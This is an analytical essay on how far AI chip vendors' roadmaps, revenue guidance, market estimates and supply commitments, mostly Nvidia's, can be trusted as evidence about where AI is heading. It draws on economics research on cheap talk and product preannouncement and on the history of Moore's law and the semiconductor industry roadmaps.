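# Hardware Vendor Roadmaps and Marketing as Evidence about Where AI Is Heading

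## What do accelerator vendors publish, and what could it tell us about AI?

An accelerator is a chip built to do the arithmetic of AI models quickly. The best-known kind is the graphics processing unit, or GPU, which engineers first designed to draw video-game images. GPUs suit AI because both jobs repeat the same simple operations over huge amounts of data. Vendors, the companies that design and sell accelerators or systems built from them, publish lists of future products, speeches, market estimates, and forecasts of their own sales. People who forecast AI read this material closely because modern AI runs on these chips and vendors see orders early.

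Accelerators do two jobs, training and inference. In training, thousands of chips process a vast body of text or other data and adjust a model's parameters, the numbers that make it up, until its predictions improve. In inference, chips run the finished model to answer requests. Jensen Huang, then head of Nvidia, the largest vendor, explained inference at GTC, the company's yearly conference, in March 2025 (Rev's transcript, *GTC Keynote with NVIDIA CEO Jensen Huang*). The chips first take in the user's whole request, which requires a great deal of arithmetic. They then write the answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and for every token they must read the model out of memory again. For a model with a few trillion parameters, that means reading trillions of bytes per token. So vendors compete on memory speed and on the links between chips as well as on arithmetic. Nvidia's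 main product is now a rack-scale system, a cabinet of 72 GPUs linked so closely that software can treat them as one machine.

AMD sells GPUs that compete with Nvidia's, Google and Amazon design their own accelerators, and OpenAI and Anthropic have begun to do the same, but Nvidia still dominates the market. *Driving Down The AI System Roadmap With Nvidia*, an article in the trade publication The Next Platform, roughly estimates that buyers spent $420 billion to $450 billion on all servers in 2025, and that 61 to 77 percent of that went to machines with Nvidia chips. The public record of vendor statements therefore comes mostly from Nvidia.

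### Why the plans are public

A buyer of accelerators also needs a site, a building, cooling and a very large electricity supply. One cabinet of Rubin Ultra, which Nvidia plans for 2027, will draw 600 kilowatts, roughly what 500 American homes use on average. Huang put the cost of a one-gigawatt site at about $40 billion over 15 years, not counting the computers. He told analysts in August 2026 that customers often have to secure land, power and buildings two or three years ahead (FactSet, *Q2 2027 Earnings Call*, 2026). Chip-making has a similar lead time. Nvidia owns no chip factories, so it books capacity at manufacturers such as TSMC in Taiwan, and it buys memory from three main suppliers, who are short of it.

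Nvidia says it publishes a roadmap, a list of future products with dates and expected performance, so that customers can plan years ahead. "This isn't like buying a laptop," Huang told the March 2025 audience, because customers have to line up land, power, capital and engineers years in advance. NVIDIA's *GTC2025 Highlights* (2025) also presents the roadmap as a matter of trust with partners who need "no surprises". Nvidia's publishing history fits this explanation. The Next Platform recounts that Nvidia published roadmaps freely between 2012 and 2017, kept them private for some years, and resumed publishing them in October 2023, when the AI boom had customers trying to secure money, land, power and cooling all at once. The June 2024 roadmap ran to 2027, and the March 2025 roadmap ran to 2028.

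Publishing a roadmap can cost a vendor sales, because a customer who knows that a better chip is a year away may wait for it. Huang joked about this on stage, calling himself the "chief revenue destroyer" after showing how much Blackwell outperformed its predecessor, Hopper. This risk makes the stated reason for publishing, planning, easier to believe. But a public roadmap also gives customers a reason not to commit to a rival, so planning is unlikely to be the whole motive.

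Roadmaps are complicated to use as evidence because other companies act on them. When data center developers design halls for 600-kilowatt cabinets and memory makers add capacity for them, they help make the roadmap come true. Its accuracy is then partly due to coordination rather than foresight.

### Six kinds of statement, from cheapest to costliest

Vendors make at least six kinds of statement, and it matters a great deal what each costs them if it proves wrong.

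**Keynote claims** cost almost nothing. At GTC on 16 March 2026 Huang said that demand for computing had risen a million times in two years. The transcript from NVIDIA (2026) shows how he got there: the computation needed for a piece of work had grown about 10,000 times, usage had "probably" grown 100 times, and he multiplied the two. He offered no source or unit for either factor, and described the result as "the feeling that we all have". Nobody could show it to be false. (Speeches also contain firmer claims, such as Huang's forecast in the same keynote of at least $1 trillion in demand through 2027. The ranking is of claims, whatever the stage.)

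**Total addressable market**, or TAM, is a vendor's estimate of all the yearly sales that it and its rivals could compete for. In August 2026 Colette Kress, Nvidia's finance chief and, since November 2026, also its interim chief executive, gave the main input to such an estimate. She said Nvidia's revenue opportunity per gigawatt of data-centre capacity had grown from roughly $18 billion with Hopper to $25 billion with Blackwell and $40 billion with Vera Rubin, the generation that began shipping that month. If the world builds ten gigawatts a year, Nvidia could compete for $180 billion a year at the Hopper figure and $400 billion at the Vera Rubin figure, with the same amount of capacity built. Part of the rise comes from Nvidia adding processors and networking to what it sells. It is hard to hold a vendor to an estimate that depends so much on what the vendor counts, and the vendor has usually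 issued a new one by the time the year in question arrives.

**An advertised multiplier** is a claim that a new product is some number of times better than an older one. In March 2025 Huang said that Blackwell delivered 25 times Hopper's output for the same electric power on a standard test, and 40 times on a reasoning model, which writes out many intermediate steps before it answers. NVIDIA's *GTC 2025* (2025), the company's written summary, opens its point on Blackwell with an unqualified "40x the performance of Hopper". The specifications in Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia enterprise GPU and CPU roadmaps* allow a rough check. A Hopper chip does 2 quadrillion operations a second on 700 watts and a Blackwell chip does 5 quadrillion on 1,200 watts, both in FP8, a format that uses eight bits for each number. That is about one and a half times as much arithmetic per watt. Running Blackwell in FP4,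 a faster but less exact four-bit format, raises the gain to about three times. The rest of the 25-fold gain has to come from memory, from linking 72 chips where Hopper linked eight, from new software and from the choice of test. Huang's figures also came from simulations. Customers can measure the chips' performance once they arrive, so an inflated multiplier does some harm to the vendor's reputation, though the vendor can usually name a workload on which the number holds.

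Vendors have more to lose from getting **roadmaps** wrong, because customers build data centers based on them. King and Savov (2024) reported that in June 2024 Huang promised a new accelerator every year, with Blackwell Ultra for 2025 and Rubin for 2026. A vendor that misses such a date leaves customers with powered but empty data halls and a reason to buy from a competitor. It can still limit the damage by shipping a few early units or renaming a product.

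**Guidance** is a listed company's formal forecast of its own revenue. In November 2025 Nvidia forecast $65.0 billion for the following quarter, plus or minus 2 percent. US securities law protects companies from liability for honest forecasts that carry suitable warnings. Nvidia attaches a long paragraph of warnings, so a miss seldom leads to damages by itself. But a miss lowers the share price within hours, and executives lose credibility with investors. Until August 2026 Nvidia gave guidance only one quarter ahead. It then forecast revenue growth of about 70 percent for all of fiscal 2028, which ends in January 2028. According to *Nvidia gave its first-ever year-ahead forecast* (Gerut, 2026), that implied $100 billion more revenue than analysts had expected.

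**Supply commitments**, the money a vendor has contracted to pay its suppliers for future parts and capacity, cost the most. Nvidia's *CFO Commentary on Second Quarter Fiscal 2027 Results* lists $279 billion of them in July 2026, up from $119 billion three months earlier. Of that, $92 billion is due by January 2027 and close to $90 billion in each of the following two years. Kress cited the commitments in August as grounds for confidence in the 70 percent forecast. *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026), secwatch.observer's summary of the company's filing, puts the total at $390 billion by late October, more than three times Nvidia's sales for the quarter.

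Nvidia lost money on a smaller set of commitments in early 2025, when the US government began to require export licences for the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed for China. The company held H20 stock and purchase obligations, and it took a $4.5 billion charge on them. Its 2026 commitments are about 80 times as large as that charge, although it could redirect much of the memory to other products. Physical volume also grew less than the commitments did, since most of the jump between April and July was for memory, and by Kress's account memory prices were rising faster than Nvidia had expected.

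The ranking helps show whether a vendor believes what it publishes. A vendor that commits to buying $390 billion of parts very probably expects to sell them, but it can be mistaken, as Nvidia was about the H20.

### What a statement could predict

Forecasters draw on these statements to predict three different things, and the evidence for one does not carry over to the others.

One is **which products will ship**, and when. Roadmaps bear on this directly, and the vendor controls much of the outcome.

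Another is **how much computing customers will buy**. The best evidence is guidance and supply commitments, but these are in dollars rather than units of computing. Kress told analysts in August 2026 that price increases would take effect at the start of fiscal 2028, so 70 percent more revenue does not mean 70 percent more chips, and newer chips will also be faster. Revenue can understate demand, since she said customers' own forecasts pointed to 100 percent growth but Nvidia could supply enough for only 70 percent growth.

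The last is **how developers will train and run models**. Vendors sometimes make claims about this directly. Huang said in August 2026 that an AI agent, a model that carries out a task in many steps with software tools, needs 15 to 100 times as much computing as a person using AI directly. Vendors also make such claims implicitly through their chip designs. Nvidia quotes Rubin Ultra's speed in FP4, a low-precision number format, and customers get that speed only if they run models in that format. By designing the chip this way, Nvidia is betting on what customers will do years later.

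None of the three is AI capability, meaning what the models will be able to do. In August 2026 Kress announced that Amazon's cloud business would install 2 million more Nvidia GPUs by mid-2028. Those chips might train a much stronger model or serve an existing one to more people. To predict capability from that order, a forecaster has to assume how customers will divide the chips between training and inference, how fast algorithms will improve, and how much capability a given amount of training produces. A chip vendor has no special knowledge of the last two. Forecasts that rely on vendor roadmaps often leave these assumptions unstated.

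### Four conditions for a fair test

Vendors have been making statements for long enough that people can check them. For the check to mean anything, four conditions have to hold.

*The statement must predate the event.* Huang's June 2024 promise of Rubin for 2026 meets this condition. His March 2026 announcement that the "inference inflection" had arrived does not, because he traced the inflection to ChatGPT, OpenAI's first reasoning models and Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, all of which customers were already using.

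*A prediction must be specific enough to fail.* "$65.0 billion, plus or minus 2 percent" and "second half of 2026" both meet this test. The scorer also has to settle beforehand what the words refer to. In March 2025 Huang announced the first Vera Rubin cabinet as "NVLink 144", counting each piece of silicon as a GPU, with two pieces in every package. Nvidia later went back to counting packages, and in November 2026 it reported shipping the product as the Vera Rubin NVL72. The planned cabinet had always held 72 packages, so someone scoring by the name alone would wrongly conclude that Nvidia had delivered half of what it promised.

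*It must beat a simple extrapolation of the trend.* Nvidia's guidance does badly on this test. In the quarter before the $65.0 billion forecast, revenue had grown 22 percent. Another 22 percent would have meant $69.5 billion, and the result, which NVIDIA (2026) reported in February 2026, was $68.1 billion. In August 2026, Nvidia forecast $108 billion, while repeating the previous quarter's growth gave about $113 billion, and the result was $115.8 billion. Companies like to beat their guidance, so they set it low, and extrapolation was more accurate in both quarters. Two quarters in a boom are a small sample, though. Extrapolation fails when the trend breaks, which is when a vendor's view of its order book should be most useful, and a test that covers only years of growth would miss that.

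Roadmaps should also be compared with what outsiders would have predicted without them. Nvidia released a new or upgraded data-centre GPU every year from 2022 to 2025, so a promise of another in 2026 added little to what an outsider could have guessed. A planned cabinet that draws 600 kilowatts is more informative, because nobody would have predicted it by extrapolating from past trends.

*A fair record of vendors' claims counts the failures along with the successes.* Vendors choose which old slides to show again, so the record has to start from the dated originals, including those for products that were never mentioned again. In September 2025 Nvidia unveiled the Rubin CPX, a chip for handling very long inputs, and planned to deliver it at the end of 2026. The chip was absent from the roadmap that Huang showed the following March, though The Next Platform thought it might still return in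 some form. In the same keynote Huang showed the previous year's performance slide again. He said he had claimed a 35-fold gain per watt for Blackwell a year earlier, and that the research firm SemiAnalysis had since put it at 50. The figures he gave in March 2025 were 25 for equal power and 40 on a reasoning model.

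## Why might a vendor know more than outsiders, and why might it mislead?

Forecasters who rely on a vendor's statements assume that the vendor has information they lack and reports it faithfully. Economists and accounting researchers have studied both assumptions for decades, mostly in industries other than AI chips.

### What a vendor can see

A vendor's most obvious advantage is that it knows what customers have ordered, and its largest customers also tell it what they expect to order later. Kress drew on such private figures when she described customers' growth forecasts in August 2026. The vendor also hears when and where customers plan to open new sites, so it can combine the plans of cloud companies that would not share them with one another.

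Some AI laboratories now also work with vendors on chip design. In November 2025, Nvidia and Anthropic announced that they would adapt future Nvidia chips to Anthropic's models. To do that, their engineers almost certainly have to discuss what sort of models Anthropic expects to run a few years later.

A vendor's orders record what customers want to buy, which may be more than they can use. When chips are scarce, a customer can order more than it needs, or place the same order with two vendors, and cancel later. The vendor also has no special knowledge of whether the public will pay enough for AI services to justify buying the chips.

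Researchers can test whether insiders forecast better than outsiders, because company managers and stock analysts both publish forecasts of the same profits. *Do Managers Always Know Better?* (Hutton, Lee and Shu, 2012) compared their forecasts of annual earnings per share (a company's profit divided by its number of shares). Analysts did better when a company's fortunes moved with the wider economy, for example with gross domestic product or energy costs. Managers did better when profits depended on their own decisions in ways that were hard for outsiders to anticipate, as when a company had unusually large inventories, had idle capacity or was losing money. Neither group had an advantage for companies whose results followed those of their industry.

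How this carries over to accelerators depends on what is limiting sales. While Nvidia can sell everything it can get made, its revenue next year depends on how many parts it has secured and how fast its suppliers can assemble them. Its managers know this and analysts have to guess. Once supply catches up, revenue will depend on how much AI companies want to spend. That is a question about the whole industry, and Hutton and colleagues' results give little reason to prefer the vendor's answer to it. So a vendor's forecasts may lose their advantage at about the time a boom ends. (Profit one year ahead is also a nearer target than the size of a market in 2030, and nobody should assume that skill at the one carries over to the other.)

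Some evidence points the other way. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Economic Downturns and the Informativeness of Management Earnings Forecasts* (2021) summarises research which found that managers' forecasts became relatively more accurate during downturns, and that investors treated them as more informative. The researchers considered whether investors were simply overreacting to bad news, but share prices did not bounce back in the following weeks, as they should have after an overreaction. These findings are compatible with those of Hutton and colleagues, since managers can gain on analysts in a recession without overtaking them. They also fit what one would expect in an AI bust, when a vendor would probably hear of cancelled orders before outsiders did, though it might not tell the public promptly.

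### Reasons to exaggerate, and reasons to understate

Executives usually own a good deal of their company's stock, and a claim that the market will be enormous can raise the stock price years before anyone can check the claim. Vendors also want customers to wait for their next chip rather than buy a rival's current one. They would like competitors, and the investors who fund them, to conclude that the market has no room left.

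A less obvious reason for a vendor to give its suppliers a high forecast is to get memory makers and chip factories to expand. If they expand and demand then disappoints, the suppliers own the idle factories. They understand this, which is one reason they ask for binding contracts or money in advance. The vendor also has a reason to hold back, because telling memory makers how desperately it needs memory invites them to raise prices.

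Vendors also have reasons to understate, most clearly in their guidance, which they like to beat. Analysts help them do so. Over five years, an average of 72 percent of S&P 500 companies beat earnings estimates each quarter, according to FactSet figures cited in Chicago Booth's *How to Listen for the Hidden Data in Earnings Calls*. Earlier research described in the same article found that analysts start a quarter with higher forecasts and lower them to beatable levels near its end. The American Accounting Association describes a study of analysts who knew of good news but left it out of their earnings forecasts, conveying it instead in other upbeat predictions. The professors who ran the study attributed this largely to a wish to please the companies' managers.

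Low guidance can still be useful. Hilary, Hsu and Wang (2013) argue that a manager whose forecasts are always too low by a similar amount tells investors more than one whose forecasts are right on average but erratic, because investors can correct a steady error. In the two Nvidia quarters described earlier, revenue came in about 5 percent and then about 7 percent above guidance. If that pattern held, a reader could add 6 percent to the next guidance figure and come close. The estimate would be too high in the first quarter when management stopped guiding low.

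Companies may also keep quiet about future products. The standard example is Osborne Computer, an early maker of portable computers. It announced its next machine too soon, customers stopped buying the existing one, and the company filed for bankruptcy. Large companies also worry that antitrust authorities may treat an early announcement as an attempt to injure competitors.

The bias therefore depends on the kind of statement. Guidance for the next quarter is probably too low, while market estimates and performance claims are probably too high, so applying the same discount for "vendor hype" to all of them would make the guidance less accurate.

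### Cheap talk and costly signals

Economists call a message cheap talk when the sender gives up nothing by sending it, nobody can verify it at the time and no contract enforces it. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) analyzes how much such a message can convey when a better-informed party sends it to someone whose decision affects them both. The sender can credibly report only which broad range the truth lies in, but the message can convey more when the two parties want more similar things.

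Suppose demand could grow by anything from 0 to 100 percent next year, with every figure equally likely. Suppliers want to expand by exactly as much as demand grows. The vendor knows the true figure and wants them to expand by 10 percentage points more, because a shortage hurts it more than a glut does.

Suppliers cannot trust exact growth figures, because a vendor they believed would add 10 points to each one. They can trust a vendor's choice between two words, "modest" for growth below 30 percent and "strong" for growth above it. Suppliers who hear "modest" expand by 15 percent, the middle of that range, and those who hear "strong" expand by 65 percent.

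- A vendor that expects growth of 20 percent wants suppliers to expand by 30. Since 15 is closer to 30 than 65 is, it truthfully says "modest".
- A vendor that expects 40 percent wants them to expand by 50. Now 65 is closer, so it truthfully says "strong".
- The border has to lie at 30, because a vendor there wants an expansion of 40, which is exactly halfway between 15 and 65.

If the vendor wanted an extra 25 points or more, the border would fall to zero and its words would tell suppliers nothing.

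The same vendor should be more believable to some audiences than to others. A customer building a data hall and the vendor supplying it both lose if the hall stands empty, so the vendor has good reason to give that customer a realistic delivery date. It has much less reason to correct an investor who overestimates the 2030 market. By this reasoning, a roadmap date deserves more trust than a market estimate, even when the same executive gives both in one speech.

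A vendor's message can carry more information if it is a costly signal, meaning that it costs more to send when it is false than when it is true. A binding order for memory costs a vendor little if the chips sell and a great deal if they do not, so a vendor that privately expects weak sales will avoid signing one. A lavish keynote costs the same whether or not demand arrives, so it gives no information about demand, however expensive it is. This is the reason to rank supply commitments above keynote claims.

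Most vendor statements fall somewhere between a remark with no consequences and a binding contract. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* models this middle ground, in which the sender can lie but is penalized for it. Nearly all senders then inflate their claims. Listeners know this and can correct for it, except at the top of the scale, where many different senders make the same highest claim and can't be told apart. Advertised multipliers seem to work similarly. A buyer who knows that a vendor's figures are usually twice what customers get can halve the next one, but this correction fails if every new chip is announced with the biggest number the marketing department can defend.

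### Announcing products before they exist

Roadmaps are an example of an old practice that economists call preannouncement. *Installed Base and Compatibility* (Farrell and Saloner, 1986) explains why it can decide which technology wins when goods become more useful as more people use compatible ones. Early buyers of a new, incompatible product have few other users to share it with, so people may stay with an old product even when a better one exists. Suppose a better product will arrive in a year. If nobody knows, this year's buyers choose the old product and increase its lead. If the company announces its plans, some of them wait, and the new product launches with a smaller lead to overcome and its first customers ready.

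An AI chip becomes somewhat more useful as more people use chips from the same vendor, because programmers write software for that vendor's tools and other programmers build on it. Nvidia's tools, called CUDA, have the most users. A rival can announce a chip early to persuade buyers to wait before adopting CUDA, and Nvidia can do the same to keep customers from leaving in a year when a competitor has the better chip.

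Farrell and Saloner considered only truthful announcements, and even those may strand users of the old product and later buyers who would have preferred it. So a vendor's wish to sway buyers does not show that its roadmap is false. There is some evidence that announcements sway buyers. A 2003 study by Dranove and Gandal found that the announcement of DIVX, a rival disc format that soon failed, slowed the adoption of DVD.

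*Vaporware* (Choi, Kristiansen and Nahm, 2005) considers whether companies lie about their upcoming products. The title is the industry's word for products that companies announce and then deliver very late or never. The question had come up in the US government's antitrust case against IBM, which had announced its System/360 computers long before they were available. Economists who defended IBM argued that a company caught lying would lose its reputation, so deliberate falsehood was highly improbable.

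Choi and colleagues built a model to see when that defence holds. A company develops one product and later another, and it learns whether each is good or mediocre before its customers do. Customers choose between buying an existing product now and waiting, and they have no recourse if the company misleads them. The company always gains when more of them wait. When it announces the second product, it has no future reputation to protect, so it would praise anything, and customers ignore what it says. If it admits that the first product is mediocre, it loses some sales but is more likely to attract customers next time. This benefits a company with strong research most, because it expects to have something good to sell by then. In the model, strong companies therefore tell the truth about the first product and weak ones lie. Customers cannot tell in advance which kind they face, so they discount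 what they hear, but they still end up better off than if announcements were banned.

An established vendor that releases a chip every year is like the strong company. A start-up that has only one chip and is running out of money is closer to the weak one, as is a large vendor about to abandon a product line.

The evidence on delays comes mainly from before the AI boom. Bayus, Jain and Rao (2001) examined 123 important software products that companies had announced in advance between 1985 and 1995, and found that 47 percent arrived more than three months late. They argued that companies sometimes deliberately announce products too early to discourage rivals from developing their own. *Vaporware, Suddenware, and Trueware* (Ofek and Turut, 2013) likewise describes conditions in which an established company may make a false announcement to keep others out of a market of uncertain value.

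However, Bayus and colleagues also found that long delays were less common among larger companies, which have the most to gain from scaring off newcomers. That counts somewhat against deliberate deception as the main cause of delays. But larger companies may have fewer long delays just because they have more engineers to rescue a late project.

*When Is a Preannounced New Product Likely to Be Delayed?*, by Wu, Balasubramanian and Mahajan, describes a survey of senior marketing executives in computer hardware, software and telecommunications. The researchers wrote to about 1,250 executives and got usable answers about 113 products that companies had announced in advance. About 70 percent of the products were late, by 9.3 weeks on average and a year at most. Delays were longer when the company announced the product to answer or pre-empt a competitor, and when the product was more innovative.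 The clearest result was that delays were shorter in companies whose departments worked well together. Dominant companies, and those whose partners could punish them, also had shorter delays, though the statistical support for both findings was weaker.

Wu and colleagues found that delays were longer when a new product would replace one of the company's existing products. They had expected shorter delays, since customers would put off buying while they waited. They suggest that as the release date approaches, managers become reluctant to replace a product that already makes money with an untested one.

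These answers came from the executives themselves, and only about one in six of those contacted replied, so the true rate of delay could be somewhat different. The findings point in both directions for Nvidia. It dominates its market, and its biggest customers are powerful enough to make lateness painful, but it also redesigns its systems every year and replaces products that are selling extremely well. The size of the typical delay may matter more to a forecaster. A nine-week slip often won't show in a roadmap that promises a product only for "the second half" of a year, so a vendor can meet every such date and still be late by its own internal schedule.

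Wu and colleagues thought it very hard for outsiders to tell a bluff from an honest overrun without internal documents. The link between delay and competition could reflect deception, but it could also reflect haste, because a company answering a rival may announce a product that its engineers have barely begun. Either way, a forecaster can put less trust in a date that a vendor announces days after a competitor's launch.

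Companies also lose market value when they admit missing a launch date. Hendricks and Singhal (1997) found an average loss of 5.25 percent across 101 such companies.

### What securities law punishes

Investors who sue a company for deceiving them under US law broadly have to show that it knowingly or recklessly misstated an important fact, or made its other statements misleading by leaving a fact out, and that they lost money as a result. Forecasts get extra protection under a safe harbour that Congress created in 1995. Private plaintiffs cannot win damages over a forward-looking statement if the company identified it as forward-looking and attached meaningful warnings about the important factors that could make results differ. They also cannot win if the statement was too minor to matter, or if they cannot prove that whoever made it actually knew it was false.

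Lawyers disagree about how far this protection goes. *Cleaning the Murky Safe Harbor for Forward-Looking Statements*, a law article, defends the broadest reading, under which proper warnings protect a forecast even if the company knew it was false. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) has urged courts to consider what the company already knew about the relevant facts. The rule for the warnings themselves is less disputed. Pillsbury's *When Is a Cautionary Statement Not Meaningful* explains that a company gets no protection from warning that something might happen if it knows it is already happening. For example, a vendor could not rely on a warning about possible order cancellations if it knew customers were already cancelling.

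The safe harbour covers only private lawsuits. The SEC can still bring its own cases, as it did against Nvidia in 2022 over what the company had left out about sales to cryptocurrency miners. According to Venable's *Forward-Looking Statements* (2024), SEC staff generally consider it misleading to project only the favourable items, or to project sales without a measure of profit.

For a forecaster, the most useful distinction in these rules is between facts and predictions. A company that says "Customers have ordered $50 billion of chips" when it knows this is untrue risks serious liability, but the safe harbour covers a forecast such as "We expect customers to order $50 billion of chips." Remarks as vague as Huang's about a million-fold rise in demand carry almost no legal risk, because courts tend to hold that no reasonable investor would rely on general enthusiasm. The law protects people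 who trade the company's securities, so customers who delay a purchase because of a roadmap have to rely on their own contracts for any remedy, and researchers who base an AI forecast on a roadmap have none.

### How far a statement should move a forecast

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence, can be used to quantify how much weight a vendor's statement deserves. The weight depends on how much more likely the vendor would be to make the statement if it were true than if it were false.

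As an example with invented probabilities, suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 50 percent chance that demand for accelerators will boom, and the vendor then raises its forecast. Vendors like to raise forecasts, so say it would do this with probability 0.95 if a boom were coming and 0.7 if not. The forecaster's estimate rises to 0.95 / (0.95 + 0.7), or about 58 percent. If the vendor instead signs binding supply contracts, which it would do with probability 0.8 before a boom and 0.2 otherwise, the estimate rises to 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.2), or 80 percent.

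| What the vendor might do | Probability if demand will boom | Probability if it will not | Belief if the vendor does it | Belief if it does not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raise its forecast | 0.95 | 0.70 | 58% | 14% |
| Sign binding supply contracts | 0.80 | 0.20 | 80% | 20% |

As the last column shows, a raised forecast is weak evidence because the vendor would probably have raised it anyway. For the same reason, a failure to raise it is strong evidence, lowering the belief from 50 percent to 14. A forecaster who collects only the optimistic announcements misses the more informative evidence.

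The example leaves out a lot, most importantly the vendor that is sincere but wrong. Managers can be badly overconfident about their own companies. BNN Bloomberg's *Company earnings guidance is wrong about 70% of the time* quotes Paul Hribar, an accounting professor at the University of Iowa, on a study that asked managers how likely their earnings were to fall within their own forecast range. Even when asked for an honest assessment, they greatly overestimated the chance.

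Now suppose the vendor in the example may be mistaken. It comes to believe in a boom with probability 0.9 if one is coming and 0.5 if not, because its customers may be caught up in the same enthusiasm. It signs contracts with probability 0.85 if it believes in the boom and 0.1 if it does not. When the contracts appear, the forecaster can be 95 percent sure that the vendor believes in the boom, but the chance of an actual boom is only 62 percent. Larger contracts would barely help, since even complete certainty about the vendor's belief would raise that figure only to 64 percent. A costly signal can show that the vendor is honest without improving the vendor's information.

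The example also treats each statement as separate evidence. If the two signals were independent, seeing both would raise the belief to 84 percent. But a vendor that has just signed large contracts will almost certainly raise its forecast too, so the second signal adds little. Similarly, when a chip designer, a memory maker and a server assembler all report strong demand, they may all be repeating the plans of the same few cloud companies.

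Contracts also vary in how binding they are. A vendor may be able to cancel, postpone or resell what it has ordered, and the easier that is, the less the contract commits the vendor and the weaker it is as evidence. Customer orders are also weaker evidence when the vendor has helped to finance those customers, as Nvidia has done, because the vendor's own money may be funding some of the demand it reports.

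## How well did earlier chip roadmaps and sales forecasts predict computing?

Chip makers have published plans and forecasts since the 1960s, which leaves a long record to compare with what happened. Forecasts of how many transistors (the tiny switches that do a chip's work) would fit on a chip held up fairly well for decades. Forecasts of how fast chips would run were far too high. In 2004, sales of Itanium, a server processor from Intel, were about a twentieth of what a prominent forecast had predicted.

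### Moore's law

In 1965 Gordon Moore, who ran research at the chip maker Fairchild and later co-founded Intel, published an article about the cost of making chips. Putting more components on one piece of silicon spreads its cost over more of them, but it also makes a flaw more likely to ruin the whole chip, so beyond some number the cost per component rises again. Moore plotted the number of components that minimized this cost in each recent year and found that it had doubled annually. He used five data points to predict ten more years of doubling, to 65,000 components on a chip by 1975, and the prediction proved quite accurate.

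Moore's forecasts drew partly on inside knowledge. The last point on his graph was a product that Fairchild had not yet released, and he later estimated that his position put him a year or two ahead of most people. In 1975 he cut the rate to a doubling every two years, partly because he knew of a new kind of memory chip. He expected it to pack components so tightly that clever layout could add little more, and he thought growth would slow by about 1980. The new memory failed because natural background radiation disturbed it, and growth slowed to his predicted rate almost at once, years earlier than he had expected.

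People have since applied Moore's "law" to memory density, processor speed and general performance, and journalists often quote a doubling time of 18 months that isn't in Moore's papers. With so many versions, it is easy to pick one that still holds. Memory chip density is a fairer test because the chips' design changed little. It doubled about every 26 months from the late 1970s to the mid-1990s.

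### The industry roadmaps

By the early 1990s American chip makers had lost much of the memory market to Japan and faced research costs that few could afford alone. In 1992 their trade association organised the first industry roadmap, a schedule of technical targets that competing companies write together. According to Kyu's *Semiconductor Technology Roadmaps*, the National Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors (NTRS) followed in 1994 and 1997. The International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors (ITRS) then added experts from Europe, Japan, Korea and Taiwan, and ran until 2015.

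The writers began with a target, at first a fourfold increase in memory per chip every three years. Groups of specialists then worked out what each part of the industry would have to deliver over the next 15 years. They coloured an entry white if manufacturers already had a solution, yellow if they knew of one, and red if nobody did. Engineers called a solid block of red a "red brick wall". In the 2001 edition, the wall for memory cells was 12 years away. Researchers had a solution by 2007, a radical change to the transistor's structure, and manufacturers had put it into production by 2013.

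Kyu also gives the 1994 schedule for the smallest features on a chip, and the dates when Intel's processors reached each size.

| Smallest feature (micrometres) | 1994 roadmap | Intel |
|---|---|---|
| 0.35 | 1995 | March 1995 |
| 0.25 | 1998 | January 1998 |
| 0.18 | 2001 | October 1999 |
| 0.13 | 2004 | July 2001 |
| 0.10 (Intel: 0.09) | 2007 | May 2004 |
| 0.07 (Intel: 0.065) | 2010 | January 2006 |

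The comparison is rough because the planned dates are for memory chips, Intel's are for processors, and manufacturers' names for their processes gradually stopped matching any real dimension on the chip. Still, the roadmap was accurate for the first few years and then about four years too pessimistic.

The roadmap was too optimistic about memory per chip. According to Kyu, the industry doubled capacity per chip every two years, which multiplies it by about 180 over 15 years. The roadmap's target would have multiplied it by about 1,000. Smaller features could supply only a doubling in each planned fourfold increase, and the rest had to come from larger chips or better cell designs.

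Later editions of the ITRS roadmap were sometimes less accurate than earlier ones. The 2001 edition forecast that a memory cell, the area that stores one bit, would measure 0.0041 square micrometres in 2013. The 2013 edition gave 0.0047 for that year, so the 12-year forecast was about 13 percent too small. The 2011 edition's forecast for 2013 was 0.0031, which was a third too small even though it looked only two years ahead. Between those two forecasts, the ITRS had sped up its schedule in response to a breakthrough, and the industry could not keep up.

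### Did the law predict progress or organise it?

Pollock and Williams (2010), in *The business of expectations*, describe how sociologists have explained Moore's law as a self-fulfilling prophecy. In this account, engineers and executives believed that chips would keep improving at a certain pace, so they funded the research needed to sustain it, which gave others reason to believe in that pace too.

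*Driving Semiconductor Innovation* (2020), a business history of Fairchild and Intel, treats Moore's law as closer to a deliberate tool. Intel could keep pace only if other companies developed the necessary materials and machines in time. Moore and his closest associates therefore promoted the law heavily and set up the national and international roadmaps to steer the whole industry. Managing the roadmaps also strengthened Intel against its competitors. Nvidia's roadmap serves a similar purpose today.

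Moore himself recalled a more modest role for his forecast, saying he doubted that anyone in 1975 was planning a business around it. The two accounts may describe different periods, since the roadmaps came almost two decades later.

Competition is another possible explanation. Around 1980, most American companies making the next generation of memory chips, which held 64 kilobits, tried to include innovations meant for the generation after it and ran into delays. Japanese manufacturers improved their existing design instead and reached the market almost two years earlier. When a few American firms supplied everyone, a shared delay would have postponed the whole generation, but now it let competitors take the market, so companies had to keep up whether or not they believed in Moore's law.

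Kyu found it difficult to show that the roadmaps caused the industry's progress. Nobody was responsible for meeting the milestones, and the people who wrote the roadmaps controlled no research budgets. But about 73 percent of the contributors to the 2005 edition came from industry, and companies would probably not have lent out their experts for years to produce something useless. Intel reached several milestones early, which suggests that companies did not simply follow the schedule. They seem to have used it to judge how fast they had to advance to stay ahead.

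Pollock and Williams have a more basic objection to the self-fulfilling account. The account invites the conclusion that any vision will come true if enough trusted people accept it, regardless of its content or how they arrived at it. The industry's clock speed forecasts are a good test of that conclusion because the same experts published them in the same documents.

### Clock speed

A processor's clock speed is the number of steps it takes per second, and one gigahertz (GHz) is a billion steps per second. Around 2000, the roadmap predicted that processors would pass 10 GHz. Almost two decades later, Kyu described typical speeds as a little over 3 GHz.

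During each clock step, electrical signals have to pass through a chain of transistors. Engineers can shorten the steps by using faster transistors or by splitting the work so that each step has a shorter chain. In the 1990s, each method made chips about 1.4 times as fast per generation, so together they doubled the speed. Kahng, who co-chaired the group that set the roadmap's clock-speed figures, writes in *The ITRS Design Technology and System Drivers Roadmap* that by 2001 designers had shortened the chains about as far as they usefully could. The group cut its forecast of clock-speed growth to 17 percent a year, the rate at which transistors were getting faster, and had to cut it again in later editions.

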